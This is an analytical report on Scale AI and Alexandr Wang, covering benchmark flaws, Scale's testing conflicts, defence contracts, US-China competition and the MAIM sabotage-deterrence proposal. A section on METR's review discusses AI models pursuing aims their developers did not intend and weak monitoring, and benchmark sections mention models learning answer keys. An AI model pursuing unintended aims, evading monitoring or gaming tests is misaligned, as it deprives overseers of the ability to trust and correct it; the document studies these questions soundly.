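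Some of that rise comes from the tools, which include web search. An online summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them. Even the score without tools is far above the earlier 8 percent. Web search also lets a model look up published questions, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts, and counted any answer taken from such a source as wrong.

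Some of the exam's official answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) that published research directly contradicted about 29 percent of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Experts who rechecked questions in these fields for the exam's organisers disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. If 18 percent are wrong, someone who knew everything would score about 82 percent, and a model that scored 95 percent would probably have learned the answer key. The organisers have since released a refined 1,000-question version called Diamond, on which Scale Labs lists a best score of 60.6 percent.

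SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It asks models to fix real bugs in public software projects, and runs tests to see whether each fix works. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group, OpenAI judged in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Kang had already found in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025) that fixing the benchmark's own bugs changed 24 percent of the rankings. Private questions would have dealt with the contamination, but faulty tests are harder to find when outsiders can't look at them.

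Liu writes that OpenAI now recommends Scale's own SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale Labs built part of it from 276 problems in 18 start-ups' private code, and holds back another 858 problems entirely. The Center for AI Safety still found loopholes in the test's setup, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes them and the center's fixes. By autumn 2026 the best score on the full second version was 99.4 percent, so this test can no longer be used to distinguish the best models either.

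The Remote Labor Index, also from Scale and the Center for AI Safety, comes closest to the expert testing that Wang wanted. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

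The index has 240 projects, so the best agent went from 6 successes to 99 in about a year. Small gaps mean little on a test this size. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra in Scale Labs' ranking, 21.25 to 20.83 percent, is a single project. A good score also doesn't mean a model is dependable at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

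### How long a model may think

In June 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown criticised benchmarks for a different reason in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. He told Sarah Guo that a single score doesn't show how much computing power a model used to answer. GPT-5.5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks, and people were sceptical until they tried it. Brown explained that GPT-5.4 had thought for much longer to get its scores.

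Testers could run early models until they stopped improving, which happened after a short time. Brown said that some newer models can keep improving for weeks with the right software around them, which is too long to wait. He wants testers either to set a budget or to plot performance against computing power.

A developer can also raise a model's score by running it several times and choosing the best answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time would reach 67 percent with five attempts, if the developer could always pick out a correct answer when there was one. Running it five times would cost five times as much without making the model itself any better.

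Brown's example makes his employer's newer model look good, but independent evidence supports his argument. The UK's AI Security Institute ran leading models with large budgets on tasks from cybersecurity to healthcare and found that tests with fixed budgets can understate what the models can do. Brown agreed with Wang that private questions help when models have been tuned to a test. But a private test that reports one number per model, as SEAL's did, still has the problem Brown described.

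### Can Scale grade its own customers?

Scale called itself a "third-party model evaluator" when it launched the SEAL rankings, while also selling training data to some of the companies it ranked. SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) reported that OpenAI, a customer, came first in three of the four subjects. Intel Capital's *Scale AI Raises $1 Billion Series F* lists Meta and Amazon, which both develop models, among those that first invested in Scale the month the rankings launched. Meta now owns 49 percent of Scale.

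In autumn 2026 Meta's models led at least five of Scale Labs' roughly 20 rankings, and held all three top places in finance, law and crisis support. Anthropic's models also led at least five, including those for SWE-Bench Pro, so Scale is not arranging for Meta to win everything. There is also no public evidence that Scale gave Meta any test questions, but a customer's model could benefit without seeing them. If the same company decides what a good legal answer looks like both when it makes training data and when it writes tests, the model can learn those standards from the training data.

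*Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* notes that private benchmarks lack the transparency of open ones. Scale could fairly reply that few others can recruit so many experts, and that its rankings would be worthless if nobody trusted them, but neither point lets an outsider check a result. Scale promised in 2024 to have outside organisations help review its work. Sharing a benchmark with another organisation goes further, as with the Remote Labor Index, for which the Center for AI Safety publishes its own ranking. Releasing old questions, as Scale did with GSM1k, also helps, although outsiders have to wait to check the results.

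### What a score shows about safety

Wang suggested that testing would show governments whether AI systems were "safe and secure". A capability test can show this only partly. A model that cannot carry out a dangerous task cannot cause harm by doing so, but a government cannot tell from a high score in coding or law how the model will use that skill.

*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026) showed the limits of this argument. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. Reassurance based on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. METR also called the report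 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Brown said that most AI companies' safety policies do not specify how much computing power to allow when testing for dangerous abilities. This further weakens such tests as evidence of safety, because a model that fails to help with a weapon on a $10 budget might succeed on a $10,000 one.

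Scale does run some safety tests, such as its Fortress benchmark, which covers risks to national security and public safety. Such tests can show how a model responds to dangerous requests, but they show much less about what it would do on its own over a long task. METR's review drew on another kind of private evidence, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

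## Scale's defence work and Wang's argument about China

The US government, one of those Wang hoped to reassure, was already a Scale customer. He told No Priors that Scale's early work on satellite imagery was for the US Defense Department, and that the technology later became "critical" in the Ukraine conflict. He also promised new features for Scale's software for government users, Donovan, which he called an "AI staff officer". Much of the work he had in mind for it was "pretty boring", such as writing reports, filling out forms and moving information from one place to another.

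The episode's transcript does not mention China. Wang already had firm views on China, and the record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Man and Machine* (2023), reprints his essay "The AI War and How to Win It". Within five weeks of the podcast, he gave two long interviews about China elsewhere.

### Satellite images and the war in Ukraine

Contract records support the first claim. Jamison (2025) reports that Scale won a $90.8 million Army contract in September 2020. Wang told Thompson in *An Interview with Scale AI CEO Alex Wang* (Stratechery newsletter, 20 June 2024) that the military's specialised sensors record things most people never look at, such as foreign troop movements. Scale could not give the labelling of this data to its worldwide gig workforce, so it trained people at a site in St. Louis to do it.

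Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, writes that the St. Louis staff label infrared and radar images, and that some of their work goes into "aided target recognition", where software points out possible targets to a person.

The Ukraine claim is harder to confirm. According to Defense One's *How AI Could Predict The Damage to Ukraine from Russian Missiles* (2023), Scale began buying images of Kyiv, Kharkiv and Dnipro in March 2022, covering about 2,000 square kilometres and 370,000 structures. To assess damage, not to find targets, software compared pictures of the same place over time and picked out changes in a building's outline that suggested a hit.

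Scale gave the datasets to Ukraine's military. Shands Pickett, a Scale executive, believed the military was using them for real-time damage assessment, because people had downloaded them about 200,000 times. But Scale had also planned to release data to AI developers in general (Scale AI, 2022), so the downloads don't show how much the military used the datasets. The project was real and probably useful, but the evidence that it was "critical" comes from the company itself.

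### What Donovan and Thunderforge do

Donovan takes in large amounts of unstructured material, such as written reports, and uses a language model to search it, summarise it and draft documents. The analyst or officer who asked for the work decides what to do with the results. Wang said that government customers could choose the model. Harris writes that Donovan runs on the Pentagon's unclassified, secret and top-secret networks.

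Thunderforge is more ambitious. On 5 March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, announced that Scale would lead this project to build AI for military planning, with Microsoft and the defence company Anduril. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) explains that staff officers spend hundreds of hours collecting information from incompatible computer systems before they can compare plans. Thunderforge is meant to work roughly like this:

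1. The system takes in material such as reports on units' readiness, transport timetables, stockpiles and the loads that bridges can carry. Anduril's Lattice software helps to share the data.
2. Language models from Scale and Microsoft extract the important details and look for patterns.
3. The models draft operations plans and orders.
4. The system runs simulated wargames of the possible courses of action and compares their advantages, disadvantages and risks.
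5. Staff officers review the drafts, and commanders decide.

The first users were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) quotes the original request for bids, which asked for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment". Scale promised that the tools would be "always under human oversight".

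Faster planning makes oversight harder. An officer who has ten minutes to review a plan that once took weeks may approve it without being able to check the facts it relies on. The wargames are only a partial safeguard, because a model that misses a weak bridge when drafting a plan could miss it again when testing the plan.

### Contracts and evidence of performance

The main awards are public, though Defense One (2025) reports that the value of the Thunderforge contract was not.

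| Date | Agreement | Value or ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Army contract | $90.8 million |
| March 2025 | Thunderforge prototype | Undisclosed |
| August 2025 | Army Research Laboratory, five years | $99.5 million |
| September 2025 | Agreement open to the whole Defense Department | $100 million |
| May 2026 | The same agreement, expanded | $500 million |

A contract's ceiling is the most the government can order under it, and actual spending can be far lower. The Army deal of August 2025, which Scale AI (2025) announced as worth $99 million, drew 11 bids. HigherGov, a contract database, lists 2 percent of the deal's ceiling as used, or about $2 million.

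The department-wide agreement seems to have grown much faster. Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public-sector business, told Bloomberg Government for *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original contract. Harris lists parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps among the customers. Buying is also easy because any part of the department can order from Scale without a new competition and, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026), the Pentagon's AI office pays part of the bill. So the increase is good evidence of demand, but weaker evidence that Scale's products work better than the alternatives.

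Evidence of performance comes mostly from Scale. In *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), Scale reports that it trained a small open model to write intelligence reports for an unnamed Defense Department customer. It says the model outperformed systems built on leading models, at less than 1 percent of the cost, and could run on portable devices without a network connection. The result is plausible, because a small model can do very well at one narrow task, and it would fit Wang's view that specialised data matters more than quantity. But the announcement does not describe the test or give scores. Nobody has published a measurement of whether planners who use Thunderforge make better plans or only make them faster.

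### How Wang compared the two countries

Wang's argument starts from military power. He told Thompson that technology has largely decided the outcome of wars and, paraphrasing Chinese officials, that they saw AI as a chance to overtake a richer military by investing more heavily in it. He expected AI to bring near-perfect surveillance and swarms of drones that no human force could match. At an event on 1 May 2025, transcribed in CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), he traced the concern to a trip to China, where every AI company he visited was working on facial recognition and surveillance.

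He compared the countries using the same three pillars as on the podcast. On compute, he said in ChinaTalk's *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, an interview released on 25 June 2024, that Huawei was making about 100,000 AI chips a quarter and Nvidia about a million, and that Huawei's chip was about 80 percent as good. On those numbers, Nvidia's output had 12.5 times the computing power of Huawei's. Wang thought the US should worry once the ratio of chips fell to three to one. Comparing the two companies overstates the gap between the countries, though, because Nvidia sells chips around the world.

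Wang expected electricity to become the tighter limit, and China was well ahead on power. He said it had added as much in a decade as the entire US grid supplies. At CSIS he cited an analysis of a new Huawei system that had about twice the computing capability of Nvidia's leading system and used five times the power. That is 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computation, which Wang called "almost a perfect trade" for a country that can build power plants quickly. The trade helps China only if Huawei can make enough of the systems.

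Wang thought the US and China each had an advantage in data. American companies would have to fight over copyright in court, while Chinese companies probably would not, and China had organised "data factories" where people produced training data. The US, however, attracted experts from everywhere, including China, and could use their knowledge.

Wang's view of algorithms changed the most. In June 2024 he told ChinaTalk that the best Chinese models were "basically carbon copies of American models", and told Thompson that the US would keep its lead by default. By May 2025 he was calling models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba "certainly on par with frontier U.S. models", although their makers had much less computing power. He concluded that AI competition was a "three-variable equation" and that Washington had put too much faith in compute alone.

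Chinese companies' progress helps Wang's case less than he suggested, because they caught up without buying data from Scale, which does not sell to them. They may have benefited from Scale's data indirectly by training on the outputs of American models, but that would mean an advantage in data is hard to keep. Wang had a similar worry about theft. He pointed to a Google engineer accused of copying secrets into Apple Notes, exporting them as PDFs and walking out with them. A finished model is also a file that can be copied. Wang told ChinaTalk that with security as it was, there was "no way" the US could win.

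### What he asked the government to do

Some of Wang's requests depended on how close AGI was. He told ChinaTalk that if it was imminent, the government should lock down the labs, perhaps under a single agency or a national laboratory, and accept that commercial releases would slow as a result. He also wanted large investments in chips and even larger ones in power, a team to track Chinese progress, and a national data repository to which researchers would volunteer their expertise. If AGI was approaching rapidly, he said, some of that expertise might be "drafted".

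In April 2025 he took his case to Congress, where he spoke of a "global race for leadership" (*Statement by Alexandr Wang*, 2025). Three weeks later he went over his requests at CSIS, including a national AI data reserve, more energy, AI agents throughout government and training for workers. He also wanted the US to lead the international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) so it could set standards other countries would adopt. Asked directly about export controls on chips, he called the subject complicated and did not say whether to tighten or loosen them.

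Scale could earn money from many of these proposals, since it sells data, agents and testing. CSIS, the host, had also worked with Scale on wargaming, and Thunderforge grew partly out of that work. These interests are a better reason to be careful with Wang's remedies than to reject his figures on Chinese electricity, because someone could accept everything he said about China and still prefer to spend the money on securing the labs.

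Scale's refusal to sell to Chinese labs may reflect both conviction and commercial interest. Writing for the company in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) says the policy has cost Scale revenue, which is some evidence of conviction. Fenkell also wants every company that supplies data for US defence to meet the same standard, which would put pressure on competitors with Chinese customers. Two congressional committees recommended in November 2026 that Congress examine such sales.

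### Deterrence by sabotage

On the day of the Thunderforge announcement, Wang also published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about how to stop AI from starting a war. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Wang wrote the paper with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. Hendrycks discussed it on No Priors the day it was published.

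The paper has three parts. Competitiveness means strengthening the economy and the military through AI, partly by making more chips domestically. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking chips and protecting models from theft. The third part, deterrence, has drawn the most criticism. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

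1. A state begins a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals see two possible outcomes, both bad. If the state controls the system, it may be able to dominate them. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres.
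4. The state expects this, so it does not make the attempt.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that this already described the position of the US and China. It proposed making the position more stable by putting data centres far from cities, clarifying how states would escalate, and eventually allowing inspections. It also warned against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would notice and respond. Nine months earlier, Wang had suggested to ChinaTalk that if AGI was close, a government lab might oversee all the private ones.

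A simple inequality, which is not in the paper, shows what the threat depends on. A rival gains from sabotage only if

q × H > K

where H is the harm the rival would suffer from the project's success or loss of control, q is how much an attack would reduce the chance of that harm, and K is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The authors think H is enormous and K can be fairly small, at least for a covert cyberattack. Most of their critics doubt that q is large enough, or that a rival could estimate it.

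Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments can watch data centres and chip purchases but may miss an algorithmic breakthrough that reduces the need for both. Governments might also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project, since developers can keep copies of a model and move work to other data centres. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* that the trigger for an attack has to come before AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because by then the rival may have too little time to act.

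Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that deterrence does not need perfect information, that very large projects are hard to hide, and that spies can learn a lot from a lab's staff and computers. Nuclear deterrence has also survived much ambiguity about what would trigger a response.

This is a reasonable answer to whether a rival would find a project costing tens of billions of dollars, but a less convincing one to whether the rival would know what was happening inside it. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading labs, and no visible event marks the change from helping the researchers to replacing them.

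### Slow progress and sudden advantage

Wang had forecast slow progress less than ten months before the paper, which raises the concern that AI could automate AI research and compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year. In June 2024 he told ChinaTalk that he thought a fast takeoff, such as AGI by 2027, was less likely than some of his friends did, but that "you have to take that outcome very seriously". This offers a way to reconcile the two positions, since someone can expect slow progress and still prepare for a fast takeoff.

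The mechanisms can also be compatible. Even if each skill needs its own data flywheel, AI research is itself a skill, and a model that mastered it could run the flywheels for all the others. Progress would then be slow until that point and fast afterwards. Wang did not make this exception on the podcast, and it makes his forecast much less reassuring. He could not consistently promise that society "will have time to fully acclimate" while planning for the case in which it would not.

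MAIM also deters best when progress comes in a sudden, recognisable leap, and Wang told No Priors not to expect one. Suppose a rival would suffer 100 units of harm from dominance and 5 from launching an attack. If each new model adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of dominance, stopping any one of them prevents 2 units of expected harm, which is less than the 5 from attacking. The rival therefore never attacks, even though ten such models add 20 points.

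By May 2025 Wang sounded less gradualist. He told CSIS that he and other researchers had once expected AI to take 30 to 50 years to beat the best competitive programmers and mathematicians, but it had taken less than ten. Because AI systems could improve so quickly, he said, there might be "some winner-take-all sort of dynamic".

### Whether the US and China are in a race

On 21 January 2025 Wang sent President Trump a letter on the importance of winning the "AI war". The same day, *MIT Technology Review* published *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, by the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin and the China analyst Paul Triolo. They argued that export controls push China to build its own industry, that rivalry makes cooperation on safety harder, and that both countries face the same danger from criminals and terrorists who misuse AI.

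Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a podcast discussion from June 2026, questions whether the two countries are trying to do the same thing. Private investment drives American AI, while state planning drives China's, and according to the discussion's summary, the race framework "flattens and oversimplifies" their goals. The summary adds that Chinese policymakers have reason to commit even more heavily to a self-reliant chip supply chain, much as Graylin and Triolo argued.

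The best reply is that countries can threaten each other without having the same goals. Even if China mostly wants AI for its factories, its military can use the same models to break into American networks. Wang told CSIS that the Chinese military had signed more than 81 contracts with AI companies in 2024. A government that cannot verify what its rival is doing has to plan for what the rival could do, and Graylin and Triolo's case for cooperation is weakest on verification.

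That reply justifies better lab security and competition over particular military abilities, but it does not show that one country can win AI as a whole. Wang's own evidence makes such a win doubtful, since he thought Chinese models had caught up within a year of his calling them copies, with less computing power and none of Scale's data. *Superintelligence Strategy* goes further and predicts that a country that seemed about to win would provoke an attack. Wang may have meant only that the US should stay ahead without seeking a monopoly, but "winning the AI war" describes that aim poorly, and Chinese officials could easily read it as the bid for dominance that his paper warns against.
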